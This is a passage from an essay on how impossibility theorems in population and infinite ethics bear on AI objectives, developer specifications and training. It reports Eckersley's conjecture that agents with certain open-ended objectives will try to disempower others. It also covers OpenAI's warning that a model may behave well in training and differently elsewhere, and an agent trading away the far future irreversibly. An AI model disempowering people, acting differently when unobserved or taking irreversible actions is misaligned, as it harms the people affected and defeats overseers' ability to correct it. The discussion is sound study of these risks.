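|---|---|
| Small, Mixed, Flat, Crowd | Quality |
| Mixed, Flat, Crowd, Small | Dominance addition |
| Flat, Crowd, Small, Mixed | Inequality aversion |
| Crowd, Small, Mixed, Flat | Egalitarian dominance |

But a machine that compared options two at a time and took whichever was probably better would choose in a cycle. Mixed is 75 per cent likely to be better than Small, and the same is true of Flat over Mixed, Crowd over Flat, and Small over Crowd. Someone could easily exploit the machine with a money pump, charging it for each swap until it was back where it started. One of Eckersley's decision rules avoids this by comparing all the options at once. The machine takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by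 some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Here each population has a 25 per cent chance of being best, so the machine would ask.

Eckersley concedes that any rule based on these probabilities will sometimes violate the conditions, if only by inaction. The advantage is that the machine won't violate the same condition every time. Eckersley also argues for, but does not prove, two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

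### Does learning from people help?

Letting a machine learn its objective from people's choices, instead of writing one down, does not avoid the problem if the machine learns a complete ranking. Eckersley argues that the theorems still apply in that case. This is right, because they concern the ranking itself, however it was produced.

Eckersley also claims that the conflict will show up in the machine's choices. For example, suppose the four rankings in the last table belong to four equally large groups of supervisors, each perfectly consistent, and the machine learns only from their votes on the four comparisons in the cycle. Each comparison gets a 75 per cent majority. A common way to learn from such votes is to give every outcome a score and fit the scores so that larger gaps predict larger majorities. The gaps around a cycle must sum to zero, and the four majorities are equal, so the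 best fit gives all four populations the same score. The machine would then treat Flat and Crowd as equally good, even though three quarters of its supervisors think Crowd is better, and everyone in Crowd has higher welfare than anyone in Flat.

So the theorem still applies when the agent learns its objective, but learning could help the designer decide which condition to give up. If nearly all the supervisors accepted the Repugnant Conclusion after thinking it over, their votes would fit a complete ranking quite well, and the designer would have a reason to use that ranking. Eckersley's case for uncertainty assumes that there is no such agreement and that adopting one of the disputed conclusions without it would be irresponsible.

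### Accepting one of the conclusions

Many specialists would give up the quality condition. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers, including Broome, Ng, Ord, Pivato, Fleurbaey and Beckstead, agree that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them think the conclusion is true, and others are unsure or think it matters little. Their agreement removes much of the reason for treating the simplest theorem as a proof that no acceptable objective exists.

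The 2011 theorem is harder to answer this way, because Arrhenius designed it for people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts it but gives extra weight to suffering could still reject the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, according to which a population can be better than one of excellent lives even though many of its members suffer terribly. The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since 1,000 people at welfare 100 have a total of 100,000, while 1,000 people at -100 and 300,000 people at 1 have a total of 200,000.

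Simon Knutsson disagrees with the common view that every theory in this field has unacceptable implications. He points out that some people assume, as in Arrhenius's theorems, that good lives can counterbalance the suffering of others. Anyone who rejects that assumption can reject non-extreme priority, which lets gains for happy people outweigh a loss to someone who is suffering. But the cycle of four populations contains no suffering, so this objection alone does not remove the cycle.

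Giving up transitivity would also remove the contradiction. But Arrhenius says that one can restate the theorems without transitivity, in terms of what an agent ought to choose, and that they then produce a situation in which every available act is wrong. Askell's circle of six forbidden acts was also a situation of this kind.

### Pooling moral theories

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can also give each theory a weight, such as the share of people who accept it, and choose the act with the highest weighted score. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weights should depend on the circumstances. A small robot with little time can't reliably predict distant consequences, so a theory that relies on them should get less weight. They also let the weights differ between acts, because the consequences of one act may be easier to predict than those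 of another.

With this method, an act can lose even though every theory ranks it higher. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Both of the theories that it consults rate saving the insulin higher:

| | Weight for the insulin | Score for the insulin | Weight for the patient | Score for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
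| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted score | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, which violates weak Pareto if theories take the place of people. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which women can have a higher admission rate than men in every department but a lower rate overall, because women apply more often to the most selective departments. They take the violation as a sign that context matters, not necessarily as a fault.

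The example gives some reason to think it is a fault. Two-level utilitarianism gives both acts high scores, and the patient wins because that theory has more weight for that act. If we subtract 3 from both of the theory's scores, it still scores the insulin higher by the same amount, but the weighted scores become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the insulin wins. The decision therefore depends on where a theory's zero is set, and the position of that zero may have no meaning. If the weights are the same for both acts, the zero makes no difference and weak Pareto holds. A designer who distrusts a prediction could correct the prediction and leave the weights alone.

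*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) ranks moral theories by priority, allowing ties, instead of giving them numerical weights. Each theory keeps its own kind of information, such as utilities or duties. The planner assesses each plan in hindsight from every possible outcome. An outcome counts against the plan if it violates a theory when another plan could have avoided the violation and was less likely to violate that theory. The planner picks the plan with the lowest probability of such outcomes.

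Kolker and colleagues' test case is a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16 per cent chance of surviving. If he steals, both survive with probability 0.6, but Carla may die without her insulin. Counting each death as -10, stealing at once has an expected utility of -5 and waiting -8.4, but a duty not to steal favours waiting. Kolker and colleagues exclude plans that involve chance because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision, so their planner couldn't use Eckersley's suggestion of choosing at random. The planner also works with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, so no sum of utilities diverges. But if one of its moral theories ranks populations completely, that theory must still violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions.

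### Adding one person to infinitely many

Both obstacles arise together when a population is infinite and its membership can change. Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1. The sum of differences between two outcomes must include people who exist in only one of them, and the table assigns these people 0 in the outcome where they don't exist.

| Change | Total | Average | Sum of differences |
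|---|---|---|---|
| Add one person at 5 | No change | No change | Better by 5 |
| Add one person at -5 | No change | No change | Worse by 5 |
| Add a person at 1/2 beside each existing person | No change | Falls to 3/4 | Infinitely better |
| Replace everybody with different people at 2 | No change | Rises to 2 | Incomparable |

On the total and average views, creating a person with a terrible life makes no difference, which is Bostrom's paralysis again. Extending full anonymity to different people leads to a similar result. If infinitely many people are already at welfare level 1, adding another leaves infinitely many there, so the extra life is not an improvement if we compare outcomes only by the number of people at each level.

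The sum of differences gives the natural result when one person is added, but it can't rank the replacement in the last row. Everybody who disappears loses 1 and everybody who appears gains 2, so the losses and gains are both infinite and the change is incomparable, even though the new people are all twice as well off as the old. This result depends on valuing absence at 0. If a life has to reach 1.5 to make the world better, removing each old person and adding each new one are both gains of 0.5, so the replacement is an improvement.

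For finite changes, the sum of differences leads to the same conflict as in a finite population. If infinitely many people live elsewhere and nothing affects them, adding Crowd is better than adding Small by 200,000, as on the total view. A critical level of 5 would make adding Small better, but then adding one person at -1 would again be better than adding ten people at 4.

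## Which of these results apply to AI systems that can be built?

Several of the theorems are about rankings of every possible stream, but a machine may never need to rank them all. A program is a finite piece of text, so we can list all programs, starting with the shortest. A program that takes no input generates at most one stream, so we can also list every stream that some program generates. A set is *countable* if its members can be put in such a list. The set of all streams of zeros and ones isn't countable, so most of those streams can't be generated by any program, though very short programs generate A, B, C, D, E and F.

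### Numbers for the streams that programs generate

The next few steps follow from the definitions and don't come from any of the cited works. We can turn any complete ranking of a countable set of streams into numbers with Dubey and Laguzzi's weighted sum, which adds an amount for each benchmark that a stream equals or beats. Here the benchmarks are the streams in the set. If x is better than y, then by transitivity x's total includes every amount in y's total. It also includes the amount for x itself, which y's total doesn't, so x's total is higher.

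Svensson's complete ranking therefore yields a social welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity on this smaller set. Basu and Mitra's theorem that no such function exists doesn't apply here, because their proof requires a separate gap on the number line for every real number r. A program can generate the stream x(r) only if it can compute r, and only countably many real numbers are computable, so there are enough fractions to put a different one in each gap.

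We don't need the axiom of choice to rank the listed streams either, although Lauwers and Zame proved that any such ranking of all streams is non-constructive. We can start from Suppes-Sen dominance and go through the pairs of listed streams in a fixed order. Whenever the earlier steps leave a pair unranked, we rank the stream listed earlier higher. We reach every pair after finitely many steps. According to *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), complete rankings that satisfy Pareto and anonymity on the full set of streams need strictly more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do.

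The new ranking is still arbitrary. Whether C beats D may depend on which has the shorter program, and that depends on the programming language.

Askell's theorem, that no complete ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and permutation invariance, still holds for the smaller set. Its proof needs only C, D, F and two sets of swaps, all of which a few lines of code can produce. Strong Pareto and full anonymity also still conflict, since the proof needs only C and F. A continuous utility function with finite anonymity must still give every stream the same value, because the proof only reorders and combines streams in ways that a program can carry out.

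### Can a program compute the ranking?

A ranking can be exactly defined even if no program can compute it. For any program P, consider the stream that has a 1 at every step, except for a 0 at the step when P halts. If P never halts, this stream is identical to A, but if P halts, A is better by strong Pareto. A program that could compare any two streams, given the programs that generate them, could therefore tell whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

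That argument doesn't depend on impartiality, so it also covers the discounted sum. But the discounted sum fails only mildly. If rewards are bounded, a program can calculate the sum to any accuracy, so it will eventually detect any difference between two streams' sums, and it will run forever only if they are exactly equal. For the long-run average, no finite beginning of a stream gives any information about the result.

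Wyeth and Hutter show that, in their version of AIXI, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below if the utility function is continuous and can itself be approximated from below, and if the agent treats missing probability as ignorance. The estimates rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close they are. If the agent instead treats missing probability as death and rewards can be negative, even this approximation may be impossible.

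A similar result holds in voting theory. Arrow's theorem implies that, under some plausible conditions, a voting rule for finitely many people makes one of them a dictator. Peter Fishburn used ultrafilters to show that an infinite society can avoid having a dictator. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) proves that Fishburn's result for countable societies is equivalent to a system of axioms called ACA₀. ACA₀ is weaker than the axiom of choice, but it implies the existence of sets that no program can compute, including the set of all programs that halt.

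Streams are easier to rank when they come from machines with finite memory. If such a machine takes no input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so its stream ends in a cycle. A program can rank all such streams by their long-run averages and break ties by the average lead in running total over a shared cycle. For example, C and D both average 1/2, but C's lead alternates between 1 and 0, which averages 1/2, so C ranks higher. This complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. But a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 64 billion possible states, so the cycle may be too long for anyone to observe.

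### What randomness brings back

Suppose an agent gets 1 whenever a coin lands heads and 0 whenever it lands tails, forever. Every infinite stream of zeros and ones is possible, and the chance of getting one that a program can generate is zero. To maximise expected utility, the agent also needs utilities for streams that no program can generate.

Finite anonymity and strong Pareto still conflict if we ignore a set of streams with probability zero. If a utility function satisfies finite anonymity and has an expected value, the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law again implies that almost all streams tie, which violates strong Pareto.

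The coin can be simulated by a program, as randomness on computers usually is, because only the agent's beliefs matter here. If the agent treats the weather as partly unpredictable at every future step, its beliefs cover uncountably many streams.

The agent could avoid this problem by ranking gambles directly instead of giving each stream a utility. Programs can describe only countably many gambles, so the weighted sum works again, although the resulting numbers need not be expected utilities. A simpler method is to replace each uncertain reward with its expected value, which turns the endless coin tosses into (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...). The agent can then compare its options, but it has no measure of the value of the stream it actually gets.

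### What developers train systems on

Reasoning models learn from tasks that end. For example, the model that Ayoub and colleagues train can write only up to a maximum length and receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, so its expected total reward is the chance of a correct answer. With 100,000 possible tokens and at most 10,000 steps, there are about 10^50,000 possible texts. Because this number is finite, every total reward is finite and some policy is best.

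Even this simple score is only part of the training objective. Ayoub and colleagues add an undiscounted reward for correct formatting and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

Computers also store scores with limited precision, so the set of utility levels is finite. A 16-bit number, for example, can take at most 65,536 values. With finitely many levels, a score can satisfy finite anonymity together with lower asymptotic Pareto or any of the weaker axioms, but Basu and Mitra's theorem still applies.

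With infinitely many levels, a social welfare function may exist that nobody can write down. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) shows this for Strong Equity, an axiom that favours narrowing the gap between two generations even if their total falls. A social welfare function satisfying Strong Equity exists whenever the set of levels is countable, but if the levels are ordered like the integers, any complete ranking that satisfies it is non-constructive. An explicit ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and the paper's equity axioms when the set of levels is *well-ordered*, meaning that every group of levels has a lowest member, as is true of any finite set.

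Developers also train systems on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out that people can compare only finite fragments of behaviour, because an endless history contains too much information. A person's choice between fragments depends on what they expect to happen next as well as on what they want. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and one fragment goes left with a penalty of 1 while another has a penalty of 2. If they think that going left leads to a dead end, they may prefer the fragment with the larger penalty.

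Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a fragment by its rewards plus the person's estimate of the rewards to come. They prove that, under two axioms, the rewards inferred from choices between fragments also give the person's ranking of endless futures, even if the person's expectations are wrong. The first axiom is that a person prefers one fragment to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following it. The second is that a reward function already represents their preferences about endless futures. One future is at least as good as another if its expected discounted reward minus the other's has a limit of at least 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.

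The second axiom decides much of what the theorems address. Where the limit exists, this rule satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. It also ranks C above D by 1/2, as the ranking for machines with finite memory does, so it violates permutation invariance. A designer who uses the rule ranks C above D without having asked anyone how the two compare.

Eckersley notes that when people can't say which of two outputs is better, learning systems treat the response either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good. He thinks it sometimes means the person is torn between aims that can't be traded off. Treating incomparable options as ties would also make C and F equally good, since each is incomparable with D.

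A learned model that scores texts gives a number to every text, not only those in its training data, so it also scores descriptions of C, D and F. Askell's theorem therefore already applies to those scores, which can't satisfy both strong Pareto and permutation invariance. This matters little in practice while nobody acts on the scores.

### Do deployed systems have a utility function over outcomes?

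Some narrow systems come close. A docking robot has an explicit reward for its task, and public bodies use scores that software could maximise. One such score is the health service's quality-weighted life-years. Eckersley mentions another, the US Environmental Protection Agency's "value of a statistical life", which the agency bases on what people will pay to avoid risks.

The developers of general-purpose language models describe the behaviour they want mostly in prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority. For unclear cases, OpenAI gives them lists of considerations, such as avoiding irreversible actions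 and keeping actions proportionate, but no single formula for weighing them.

Amanda Askell, who proved the theorem about infinite worlds, is the lead author of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written with Carlsmith and colleagues. The document rejects a fixed ethical framework and relies mainly on judgement, but it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions don't rank outcomes, because they restrict what Claude does without requiring it to prevent others from doing the same.

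This also means the prohibitions can't conflict with each other, because refusing to act always satisfies all of them. In Askell's circle of six acts, every option was forbidden. Anthropic accepts that this has a downside, since Claude must not undermine human oversight even to stop somebody else's biological attack. Refusing may also conflict with Claude's other values.

Neither document shows what a trained model will do. OpenAI warns that a model may behave well in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. A network might also act as if it ranked outcomes even though nobody gave it a ranking. So the documents are good evidence that the developers haven't specified a utility function over outcomes, but weak evidence about what the models have learned.

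### When would the theorems start to matter?

An agent with no fixed end date would face some of these problems if it were instructed to treat all times alike. Suppose somebody gives an agent a fund to spend on doing good and says that timing doesn't matter. If the fund always grows faster than the cost of doing good, waiting another year is always better. As in the stopping problem, an agent that always takes the better option never spends anything. A deadline would solve this, but it would also determine when the agent spends the money. With a deadline of 50 years, the agent would spend everything in year 50.

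Other results would apply to a system that ranks long-run futures. If two energy policies lead to populations of different sizes, Arrhenius's theorems apply even if the future is finite. If the future may be infinite, the system also has to deal with outcomes that can't be compared. It can explain in a written answer that neither policy is better overall, but it can't express this with a single score.

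Developers have a reasonable case for postponing infinite ethics, as long as their systems continue to accept correction. Anthropic makes a similar argument about ethics in general, saying that people don't have to settle its foundations before trying to act well, and that Claude doesn't either. It also wants people to be able to find and correct a model's mistakes, so that getting everything right the first time is less important.

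Eckersley argues that the theorems already matter even when the stakes are small, because small decisions can violate principles that people care about. Human supervisors often miss these violations, especially across a long chain of decisions. Eckersley also warns that learning from people's preferences may already build in a poor default. Only people alive now can supply those preferences, so the system may care about future people only as much as present people do.

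A default discount factor is most dangerous when an agent can take irreversible actions. Suppose the world produces one unit of value a year forever and an agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 a year. Everything from year 500 onwards is then worth about 0.66 units to the agent now, so it would give all of that up for one extra unit today. Its developer could change the discount factor later, but that wouldn't undo the trade.

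The case for waiting is strong for a system that answers questions or works on short tasks under supervision, but much weaker for one that can permanently commit resources, even if its developer can still correct it.

In the table, "idealised agent" means an agent like AIXI, with unlimited time and computing power, and "present system" means a language model that learns from finite tasks with bounded scores.

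| Result | Premise | Idealised agent | Present system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto conflicts with full anonymity (Van Liedekerke) | Endless streams such as C and F | Applies | Doesn't arise in finite tasks |
| No number respects strong Pareto and finite anonymity (Basu and Mitra) | All streams of zeros and ones | Doesn't apply to streams that programs generate, but returns with endless chance events | Doesn't arise in finite tasks |
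| Complete rankings with those axioms are non-constructive (Lauwers, Zame) | All streams of zeros and ones | Doesn't apply to streams that programs generate, though no program can compute the ranking | Doesn't arise in finite tasks |
| No complete ranking respects strong Pareto and permutation invariance (Askell) | Endless streams such as C, D and F | Applies | Applies to scores for descriptions of such streams |
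| Continuity and finite anonymity make all streams tie | Endless streams | Applies | Doesn't arise in finite tasks |
| There may be no best policy (Wyeth and Hutter) | Endless time to act and a discontinuous objective | Applies unless utility is continuous | Some policy is always best |
| Expected utility diverges (de Blanc) | Unbounded utility and belief in every computable environment | Applies unless utility is bounded | Bounded scores prevent it |
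| Rankings of gambles are reckless, timid or non-transitive (Beckstead and Thomas) | A larger payoff always exists | Applies | Doesn't arise when the top score is 1 |
| Pareto for prospects conflicts with statewise dominance (Hong and Russell) | Infinitely many people | Applies if the agent's objective covers them | Doesn't arise in finite tasks |
| Four conditions on populations conflict (Arrhenius) | A complete ranking of populations of different sizes | Applies | Applies to any score that ranks such populations |
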